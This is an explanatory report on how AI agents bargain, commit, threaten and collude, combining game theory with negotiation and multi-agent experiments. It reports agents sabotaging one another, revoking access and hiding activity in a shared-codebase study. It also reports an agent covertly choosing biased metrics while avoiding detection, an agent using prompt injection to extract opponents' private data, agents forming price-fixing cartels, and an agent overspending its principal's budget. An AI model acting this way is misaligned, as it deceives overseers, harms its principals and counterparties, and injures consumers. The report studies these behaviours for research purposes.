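Each agent wants to commit only if the other waits. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits with a probability of two thirds. Committing then earns 25 credits one time in three, or 8.3 on average, and waiting earns the same average. In 44% of cases, both agents commit and lose the whole surplus. If neither could commit, each would gain 15 credits.

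The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, applies this to advanced AI in its research agenda. Two AI systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either could verify what the other had done. Faster communication wouldn't necessarily help, because the systems could also commit faster.

After such a collision, both sides would benefit from undoing their commitments. Schelling pointed out that they may still fail to do so, because different ways of undoing them divide the gain differently. He also thought that the risk of a collision would discourage people from committing.

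### Refusing every threat

An agent that expects threats could adopt a policy of never giving in to them. Suppose an attacker demands 10 credits from a seller and threatens to flood the seller's server otherwise, which would cost the seller 20 credits and the attacker 4. Once the attacker has made the threat, the seller would lose less by paying. But if the attacker knew in advance that the seller would refuse, it would expect to gain nothing from the threat and to lose 4 credits if it carried it out, so it would have no reason to make the threat.

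The argument rests on three premises:

1. The attacker can foresee the policy before it commits to the threat.
2. Carrying out the threat costs the attacker something overall.
3. The seller can distinguish threats from offers.

If all three hold, the seller doesn't need to refuse every time. If it pays with probability r, the attacker expects to gain 10r − 4(1 − r), which is negative when r is below about 29%.

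One of Schelling's examples is an old English law that made it a grave offence to buy off pirates who raided the coast. The law made threatening the victims less profitable, though it looks cruel to them. The secret ballot works in a similar way. Voters can't prove how they voted, so nobody can tell whether a threat has worked.

#### Attackers that don't foresee the refusal

The first premise fails if the attacker doesn't know about the policy or doesn't believe it. A statement such as "I never pay" is weak evidence, because an agent that does pay has reason to say the same thing. A long record of refusals is better evidence, but the agent has to suffer some attacks to build one.

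Suppose 100 attackers could threaten the seller. If it always pays, it loses 1,000 credits in total. If it always refuses, it loses 20 credits to each attacker that goes ahead anyway, so refusing is better only if the policy deters more than half of them.

An attacker can also commit first, for example by releasing a program that floods every server whose owner refuses to pay. A target that adopts a policy of refusal after that is too late to deter the attack. Schelling wrote that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when a committed threat arrives. Attackers and targets therefore both have a reason to commit early, but if both do, the attack goes ahead and both lose.

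#### Attackers that want an example

The second premise can fail when other targets are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist. With the figures above, flooding one server costs the attacker 4 credits, but the attacker collects 190 credits if the attack frightens the other nineteen targets into paying.

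If all twenty targets always refuse to pay, the attacker loses up to 80 credits and gains nothing. The policy therefore works much better for a group than for a single target. But each target is still better off paying once it faces a committed attacker, so the group needs a way to enforce the policy on its members, such as the law against paying pirates.

The attacker may also profit from carrying out the threat. A competitor that would win customers while the seller's server was down, for example, may attack even if it doesn't expect to be paid, so refusing to pay would not deter it.

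*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers three rough conditions for extortion to work well, and Alice's button meets all of them. She could gain $1,000 and lose only $500. Refusing would save Bob $1,000 if she is bluffing but cost him $9,000 more than paying if she isn't. Carrying out the threat would hurt him far more than her. If Bob can't influence whether Alice threatens him, he should pay whenever he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press the button. The case for refusing depends entirely on his ability to influence her earlier decision whether to threaten him.

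#### Disagreement about what counts as a threat

The third premise may be the weakest. Armstrong gives the example of a company that wants to cut wages. The union regards decent pay as the default, while management says the default is a profitable company and wages should fall when the industry declines. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

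Agents could disagree about the dataset in the same way. If the seller treats any price below 55 as extortion and the buyer treats any price above 50 as extortion, they will both refuse to deal and lose the 30-credit surplus, each believing that it is only resisting a threat. Their policies of refusing threats then have the same effect as two incompatible commitments on price. The seller could also choose its default strategically, for example by declaring that any price below 65 is extortion.

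Comparing a proposal with never having met limits this abuse, because prices of 50 and 55 both leave each side better off than no contact. But an agent that accepted every proposal that passed this test would accept a price of 41, so the test can't replace bargaining over the surplus.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents could make better use of commitments if each one's behaviour depended on the other's commitments. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 with programs that read each other's code before acting, an idea known as program equilibrium.

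Two agents deciding whether to share data can face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each gains 3 credits if both share and 2 if neither does. If only one shares, it gains 1 and the other gains 4. Each agent does better by withholding its data whatever the other does, so ordinary rational agents end up with 2 each.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the standard solution. Each principal submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both principals submit this program, their agents share their data and gain 3 each. If one principal submits anything else, the other's agent withholds its data and the first principal can gain at most 2, so neither has a reason to change its program.

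Requiring the programs to be identical makes cooperation fragile, because renaming one variable would end it. If the agents are language models, even one that could read another's full instructions and parameters couldn't easily work out what the other would do.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that commitments of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. For the dataset, that includes every price from 40 to 70. Two programs could commit to 45 or to 65, so the principals would still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

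### Making conflict cheaper without settling the dispute

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose safe Pareto improvements, which avoid this choice. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the agents would have bargained under those.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield. Normally, both countries would raise armies, and two demands would lead to war. Instead, they agree not to raise armies, but instruct their commissions to act as if two demands would still lead to war. The table gives the payoffs for the first and second country.

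| Decisions | Result with armies | Result the commissions act on | Actual result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. The countries don't need to predict those decisions or agree on who deserves the desert. If the commissions would have avoided war anyway, nothing changes, and if they would have gone to war, each country is 4 points better off. Each country's instruction must be conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone could lose 5 points to an armed neighbour.

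It may be hard to verify that an agent really treats a harmless clash as a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check after the game ends. Sauerberg and Oesterheld build on it with "token games", in which players choose symbols that have no effect by themselves. The players commit in advance to actions and payments that depend on the symbols chosen.

One of their examples is a game of Chicken, in which two players either dare or swerve. If both dare, they lose 9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. With payments, the players get −2 each if both dare, 5 and 3 if only one dares, and 4 each if both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice, but no result is worse for either of them. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing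 payments made such improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

#### Will agents agree to it?

In the dataset example, the principals could agree that two incompatible commitments lead to a sale at 55 instead of no sale. If the agents still commit two thirds of the time, each agent's average gain rises from 8.3 credits to 15. This is similar to the "renegotiation" studied by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), in which programs replace a failed outcome with a better one.

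Agents may demand more once failing to agree does them less harm. If the fallback price is the midpoint between the two demands, the buyer can lower it from 55 to 53 by committing to 41 instead of 45. A seller that expects this may refuse to join the scheme. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined. To check this, the other side would need to know how the agent would have behaved in a situation that never occurred.

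Agents may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over which to use. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would do worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. But the results depend on assumptions about what agents believe and can verify. The Center also reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. Until models get better, developers would probably have to build such a scheme into them.

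### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes agents that had incompatible goals and no such scheme. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had to move the same server software from Python to another programming language. Each copy was told to use a different one, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

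All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They interfered with the others' programs, took away their access and disguised their own activity. In Anthropic's account, the agents generally did this without first making a demand backed by a threat.

Anthropic sorted settled episodes into three kinds: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent refused to keep fighting; and truce, where all three agreed on a resolution. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

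The 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes some episodes in which one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done before the three agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. The agents that made peace usually recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene.

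One piece of software can't easily be divided among three languages, and the set-up gave the agents no obvious way to compensate a loser. Schelling noted a similar problem between two cars that meet on a narrow road. Their deadlock is worse because drivers have no custom of paying for the right of way. The agents shared a model, which may have helped them understand each other, so the truce rate could be lower among agents from different companies.

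In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents organised a contest in which they built the application in each language, compared the versions' performance and agreed to keep the best one. This gave them a way to settle the dispute without further sabotage, but they still had to bargain over how to measure performance. In one episode, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others. In its written reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

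The contest resembles a proposal in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, in which agents simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. But the contest wasn't a safe Pareto improvement. The agent with the fastest program might not have been the one that would have won by force, so an agent that expected to lock out the others could have been worse off for agreeing to the contest. The Rust agent won, and the other two accepted the result and gave up on their own users' instructions.

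## Which agent gets the better deal

Most bargains involve no threats, and the agents mainly have to agree on a price. In the dataset example, any price from 40 to 70 credits suits both sides, so each principal wants to know how to move the price in its favor. A principal can choose its agent's model, write the agent's instructions, and influence the agent's manner, for instance by asking it to be friendly or forceful. So far, a stronger model looks like the most dependable advantage, while the evidence on instructions is mixed.

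### Two models in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, in free-form language and without consulting anyone.

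Anthropic ran four versions of this market with the same people. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The participants then met and handed over the goods.

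The four markets ran in parallel, so the same item could sell several times under different models. They produced 782 deals, and 161 items sold at least twice. After adjusting for the item and the market, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each advantage was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. Both estimates are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences this large, but they aren't precise. The reported statistics are compatible with a seller's advantage of anything from about 25 cents to $5.

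A lab-grown ruby shows one way the gap can arise. The Opus seller asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. The Haiku seller asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Some of the advantage may also come from finding better customers rather than bargaining harder with the same ones. Anthropic warns that the price estimates could therefore overstate bargaining skill, although a seller's principal would be equally happy with a higher price from either source.

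When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model in the adjusted comparison. The gap may be larger because the two kinds of pair traded different items. A mismatch may also cost the weaker side more than the adjusted figures can show, since they are calculated as if each side's model had the same effect whoever is on the other side.

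Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4. Some of these extra deals probably came at the expense of Haiku users. The other three markets averaged 199 deals each. Unless the second all-Opus market had more than 224, the mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the real one, so the weaker agents don't seem to have reduced total trade.

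### What the losing side noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages don't show that each deal seemed fair, because deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4. Satisfaction was also similar. Opus users rated their deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance.

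Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic showed them what they had bought and sold in each, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. With so few people, the result would have been significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. It does show that the disadvantage of having Haiku wasn't obvious to them.

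A person who sells a ruby for $35 might not notice that they got a worse deal, because they see a completed sale at a price they had agreed to accept and normally don't see the $65 that another agent would have got. These participants did see the other results, and many still ranked the weaker agent's bundle higher, perhaps because they cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars.

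### Asking an agent to be tough

Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard and open with low offers, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. These people's items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for asking prices, the difference in sale price shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell.

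The asking price is also an instruction, and it seems to have mattered more than any request about tone. But people with more valuable belongings would ask for more anyway, so the experiment can't show that a higher asking price causes a higher sale price.

Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others for comparable purchases, which again was not statistically significant. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with aggressive buyers paying anywhere from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. An aggressive instruction could therefore save a buyer as much as a better model does, and Project Deal might not have detected it. Anthropic notes some tension between its findings and those of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

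The agents could follow instructions. One participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept it up in nearly every sentence. The bargaining was still ordinary, with little sign that the instruction changed the agent's negotiating strategy. In its first post, the agent revealed that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, which a careful buyer would keep private. A seller's agent suggested $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

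### The same market, many times over

Project Deal couldn't separate the effect of aggressive instructions from the effect of the kind of person who gives them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a more controlled follow-up, Project Swap. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

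The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal because the researchers chose the instructions themselves and could repeat each market. The result still depends on which models and instructions they compared. With two similar models and two very different sets of instructions, the instructions could easily matter more.

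Project Swap also tested how well the agents knew what their principals wanted. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, rather than because they traded badly.

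An agent's error about what something is worth to its principal can outweigh any skill at bargaining. Suppose a buyer's agent believes that a dataset is worth 70 credits to its principal, but it is actually worth 45. If the agent talks the seller down from 60 to 50, it has bargained well, but its principal still loses 5 credits. In Project Deal, an agent made this kind of error when it bought its principal the exact model of snowboard he already owned.

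### One model with hundreds of different prompts

MIT researchers ran a competition in February 2025 that compared prompts instead of models. Entrants wrote the prompts, and every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. According to MIT Sloan, the inspiration was Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the late 1970s and early 1980s, where programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe an early version of the data, with 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000. Participants could test their prompts on practice negotiations, and had five days to refine the final version. Their agents then played against each other in three scenarios:

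- A buyer and a seller agreed on the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss.
- A landlord and a tenant negotiated several terms of a rental contract.
- A recruiter and a job candidate did the same for a job.

In the last two scenarios, the agents could create value by conceding what mattered less to them, as in the trade of regions for months of access described earlier.

To measure warmth, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised being friendly, sympathetic and understanding. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts independently as a check. For each participant's agent, the analysis then used two numbers, warmth and dominance, where dominance roughly means assertiveness. The basic equation was

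outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Here β₁ is the difference in the outcome associated with one extra point of warmth between agents of equal dominance, and β₂ is the corresponding difference for dominance, between agents of equal warmth. Because agents either reach a deal or don't, the researchers used a version of the equation that predicts a probability for that outcome. They also accounted for the same agents appearing in many negotiations, because 120,000 negotiations among a few hundred prompts provide much less independent evidence than 120,000 unrelated negotiations would.

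Warm agents reached deals more often in every kind of scenario, and the agents they dealt with rated the experience more highly. Where there were several terms to negotiate, warm agents also earned more points and created more total value, mainly because fewer of their talks failed. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, dominant agents claimed more, and warmth had no significant effect on the total value created.

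A cold agent doesn't necessarily get better terms from the opponents that stay. Suppose a seller whose cost is 40 credits meets two buyers. One will pay 60 to anyone, and the other will pay 50 but leaves if the seller is cold. A cold seller sells only to the first buyer, for the same 60 credits that buyer would pay a warm seller.

| Seller's manner | Gain from the first buyer | Gain from the second buyer | Average per completed deal | Average per attempt |
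|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Cold | 20 | No deal | 20 | 10 |

The cold seller looks better in completed deals because it lost the less profitable buyer, even though it never got a higher price from the same buyer. Some of the cold agents' advantage in the competition could have come from this effect, so the average over all attempts is the safer guide for a principal.

The warmth scores also came from prompts that participants had chosen to write. Those who wrote warm prompts may have been better at other things, such as explaining how to trade one term for another. Vaccaro and colleagues can't rule this out because they deliberately kept their equation simple and included no other characteristics of the prompts.

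Warmth may also matter less when one side has no good alternative, as Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, tells Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. That side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude.

#### Tactics that depend on the other side being a model

The overall winner combined ordinary preparation with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. Its prompt made the agent work through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before each offer. Walsh points out that this is classic advice for human negotiators, but an agent can follow it consistently over thousands of negotiations.

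Another agent was among the most successful at claiming value because it used prompt injection. It sent text designed to make opposing models follow its instructions and reveal their private information. A person would probably recognise such a request as improper. In the dataset example, a seller that learns the buyer's figure of 70 this way can hold out for nearly 70, so revealing it could cost the buyer far more than any difference in manner.

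Both tactics may work less well now. GPT-4o-mini answers without reasoning first, so telling it to reason gave it an ability that current frontier models already have. Newer models may also resist prompt injection better, but the competition provides no evidence either way.

### One prompt with five different models

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported that Yale researchers had studied which of five leading AI models gets the better deal when two agents bargain. The report, based on a Yale news item, named neither the models nor the winner. The study is very probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, released in April 2026. That paper also covers 15,000 negotiations among five models.

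The five models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, drawn from Craigslist and Amazon data. A worthwhile price existed for 400 of the listings, and the right result for the other 200 was no deal.

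Every model received the same type of prompt, with expert advice to open ambitiously and concede gradually, but the models used this advice differently. The most successful one followed it closely. Patience, measured by the number of rounds before the talks ended, was also associated with better results.

Strong models captured a similar share of the surplus from cheap and expensive items because they scaled their opening prices and concessions to the item's value. Weak models did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide enough that they could make mistakes and still get a good deal. This difference matters for small purchases, where a principal is least likely to check the agent's work.

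The link between style and success rests on only five models, and a model that opens boldly may also be better in other ways. As a more direct test, the researchers trained two smaller versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on examples of negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them reach fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra surplus. The reward in this stage didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals.

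The same underlying model can therefore become a tougher or a softer bargainer through training. In these experiments, neither stage improved everything at once.

### Small price gaps and broken budgets

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes another comparison of models, by a team that included Jiaxin Pei and Sandy Pentland. Buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than when the agents were equally capable, while sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit.

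These numbers measure different things, and the second isn't necessarily the larger effect. If the dataset sells for 55 credits, a 2% price cut costs the seller 1.1 credits. That is 7% of the seller's profit if its cost is 40 credits, and 14% if its cost is 47. A business with thin margins can therefore lose a large share of its profit from a difference in bargaining skill that its customers would barely notice.

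The study also found that some agents ignored their principals' limits. In one negotiation, an agent paid $900 for an iPhone when its principal wanted to spend $500. The usual price was $1,000, so the agent got a discount, but it went $400 over budget. A better bargainer might have got a lower price, but any price above $500 would still have been unacceptable.

Stricter instructions may help agents stay within their limits. The Yale prompts told agents to calculate the gain or loss before every offer or acceptance, and the agents rarely broke their limits. When there was a price within both sides' limits, each model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When there was no such price, the rate for sellers ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1, and no model exceeded 0.4% as a buyer. The two studies differed in many other ways, so the prompts may not be the only reason for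 the difference in results. For spending, a limit enforced by the payment system is safer than instructions because it works even if the model makes a mistake.

### Why instructions matter in one design and not in another

The experiments seem to disagree about instructions because they varied different things.

| Experiment | What differed between agents | What stayed the same | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
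| Project Deal | The model, and each participant's own requests | The market's rules | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| MIT competition | The strategy that each entrant wrote | The model | GPT-4o-mini |
| Yale tournament | The model | The prompt template | o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |

The agents in the MIT competition differed only in their prompts, so any lasting difference in their results had to come from the prompts. The competition can therefore show which prompts do better. Neither it nor the Yale tournament, which compared models, can show whether prompts or models matter more. Answering that requires an experiment that varies both, and even then the answer depends on how much the tested prompts and models differ.

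The instructions also differed. An MIT entrant could write a complete negotiating strategy, test it and revise it, while a participant in Project Deal might just say "negotiate hard" in a short interview, with no chance to see the effect. Opus may already have been bargaining about as hard as was useful, in which case such a request would add little.

An MIT agent that drove its opponent away got nothing from that negotiation, while a Project Deal agent that failed with one buyer could try another in the same channel. The Project Deal agent's manner in a single conversation therefore had less effect on whether the item eventually sold. Warmth helped MIT agents mainly by preventing failed talks, and that benefit is smaller in a market with many traders.

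The choice of model probably contributed too. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in their pilot tests, so their results may overstate the effect of prompts. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark that compared language models with people at a business school, found that scaffolding (extra structure that guides a model's planning) helped weaker and mid-range models a lot but frontier models only a little. If detailed instructions work the same way, they would matter most for models like the one used in the MIT competition.

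Newer models have since replaced all those in the table and in the Stanford study, which dates from the first half of 2025. The exact figures, such as $2.68 or 14%, are therefore poor guides to a bargain between current models. The general finding that a stronger model gets better terms is more reliable, since it appeared in several settings and Project Swap found something similar in 2026. But if both principals used the latest model, neither would have this advantage.

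### From an average to a single bargain

An average advantage can be real and still be a poor guide to a single sale. In Project Deal's mixed markets, 44 items sold once through an Opus seller and once through a Haiku seller, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic's test result implies that the difference varied from item to item with a standard deviation of about $9. If the differences followed a bell curve, Opus would have got the better price for about two items in three. The real differences probably didn't follow a bell curve that closely, as the $30 gap for the ruby suggests.

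For a company that makes thousands of purchases, the average matters most, and 12% of the price is too much to ignore. Someone selling one bike has a much less certain advantage, because which buyer happens to be interested could easily matter more than which model the seller uses.

The average also depends on the opponents. Liang and Xu call a model's bargaining advantage "relational, not intrinsic". When GPT-5.2 played both sides of their supply-chain negotiation, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 is a weak buyer, because the seller was the same model. To find out which model is stronger, Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max negotiate with each other. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement. One side accepted a loss in only three of them, and Qwen3-Max was the seller each time, twice against GPT-5.2 and once against Gemini.

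Research on persuasion gives another reason to test particular pairs. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) measured how often seven open-weight models changed their answers after a single exchange with a model that disagreed. Larger models were not reliably more persuasive or harder to persuade. The size of the shift depended more on the listener than on the speaker, and it also varied with the pairing. The models were answering questions about language and had no money at stake, so bargaining could be different. But a seller's arguments for its price may work on one buyer's model and fail on another.

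The best way to bargain also depends on the opponents. In the earlier example of commitments, insisting on a price is better than waiting when fewer than two thirds of opponents insist, equally good at two thirds, and worse when more do.

According to Walsh, many entrants in the MIT competition assumed that a ruthless agent would win. Warm agents therefore often faced ruthless opponents, with whom another ruthless agent would have reached an impasse. If principals respond to the results by making their agents warm, ruthless agents will meet less resistance and may do better than they did in the competition.

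## Why cooperation and conflict are hard to predict

A stronger model tends to get better terms in a single negotiation. It is harder to foresee whether agents that keep meeting will share, fix prices together or get in each other's way. The argument that nobody can reliably predict this has four premises:

1. When agents meet repeatedly, many different patterns of behaviour are equilibria, and theory alone doesn't single one out.
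2. The pattern that emerges depends on context, such as prompts and past messages, that outsiders can't see.
3. Agents that run on the same model make the same mistakes, so the mistakes don't cancel out in a large group.
4. Agents often lack the lasting reputations and the courts that make people's behaviour more regular.

### Many patterns are stable

Suppose that every day two agents face the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma over sharing datasets. Each earns 3 credits if both share and 2 if neither does. If only one shares, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. On any single day, then, an agent earns more by withholding, whatever the other does.

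Even when the agents interact every day, it is still an equilibrium if both agents always withhold. If one agent never shares, the other gets 2 credits a day by withholding too. Sharing would earn it only 1 credit that day and bring no benefit later.

Steady sharing can also be an equilibrium. Suppose each agent shares until the other withholds once, and then withholds forever. With a discount factor of d from one day to the next, sharing forever is worth

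3 + 3d + 3d² + ... = 3/(1 − d).

An agent that withholds today gets 4 credits now and 2 on every later day, which is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Sharing is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more. When d is 0.9, sharing is worth 30 credits and withholding 22. The threat to withhold forever is believable, because once both agents withhold, neither gains by sharing again.

Unequal patterns can also last. Suppose the first agent shares every day but the second shares only two days in three. The first then averages 2.33 credits a day and the second 3.33. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first agent still does better by continuing than by withholding forever. Even at the start of a day when only it will share, continuing is worth 22.6 credits to it, compared with 20 for withholding.

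The general result is the folk theorem, which *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Littman, 2012) states for long-run average payoffs. For any average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each more than its minimax value, there is an equilibrium that produces them. A player's minimax value, 2 credits here, is the payoff it can secure even if the other player tries to keep that payoff low. If the players discount future payoffs, they also have to be patient enough for the result to hold. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) notes as a weakness that the theorem gives no way to choose among these outcomes.

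#### Price wars and cartels

Anthropic tested a similar choice in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so in a single round the sellers undercut each other until the price is close to 10.

Sellers can sustain a cartel if they compete repeatedly. Suppose four sellers all charge 20 and divide 100 customers equally, so each makes a profit of 250 per round. A seller that charges slightly less makes almost 1,000 once, and then nothing if the others respond with a price war. The cartel is stable if 250/(1 − d) is at least 1,000, where d is the discount factor, so d must be at least 0.75. The minimum is 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. Patient sellers could therefore end up in either a cartel or a price war.

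When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also classes as collusion. Matching prices don't prove collusion by themselves, because sellers that compete down to cost also charge the same price, so the test is whether the price stays well above the cost of 10.

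Other experiments suggest that this behaviour isn't unique to Claude. In the simulated market of *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although their stated goal was only to maximise profit. *Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel during tasks in which the whole group was supposed to cooperate. Across nineteen models, pairs began to pursue their own advantage without being told to collude.

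These results also suggest that agents' behavior can be predictable within a single game. Theory allows many outcomes, but if real agents nearly always choose the cartel, an observer can learn to expect it from experience. The habit doesn't carry over to other games, though. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could talk to each other and would have received higher rewards by cooperating steadily, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anyone who had seen only the pricing game would probably have expected them to cooperate.

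#### When the theorem doesn't apply

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) notes that the folk theorem assumes that players observe each other's actions perfectly and can remember any length of history. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that when observation is imperfect and each player's action barely affects what the others see, every equilibrium of the repeated game is close to an equilibrium of the single-round game.

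Suppose 1,000 agents see only a rough count of how many shared yesterday, typically off by about 50. An agent that withholds lowers the true count by one, which nobody can detect or punish, so every agent does better by withholding. Theory may therefore predict more about a large anonymous market than about two agents that know each other well. A public board with exact prices makes punishment possible, because every seller can spot a price cut at once.

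### Context that outsiders can't see

A single sentence in a prompt can determine whether agents overload a shared system. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three agents each decided in every round whether to request a resource that could serve only one of them. An agent scored a point if it requested the resource and the system didn't overload, or if it held back and the system did. Otherwise, it lost a point. The agents saw recent totals but couldn't communicate.

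In some runs, the researchers gave all three agents the same personality. The table shows how often the system then overloaded.

| Personality in the prompt | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Expects trends to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

If each agent had requested at random with a probability of one third, the overload rate would have been 25.9%. Someone who knew the models, rules and capacity, but not the personality, could not have predicted whether overloads would be rare or almost constant.

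The way a status report presents information can strongly affect what agents do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. One server had failed and recovered, but the report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. The researchers told the agents that a failed server could recover. They compared a compact report with a longer one that listed the same capacities but gave a separate time for each server and labelled the figures as delayed. With the compact report, 1.4% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried the recovered server, and with the longer one 99.3% did. For GPT-6 Luna, the share rose from 0.7% to 58.3%.

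#### Five simulated towns

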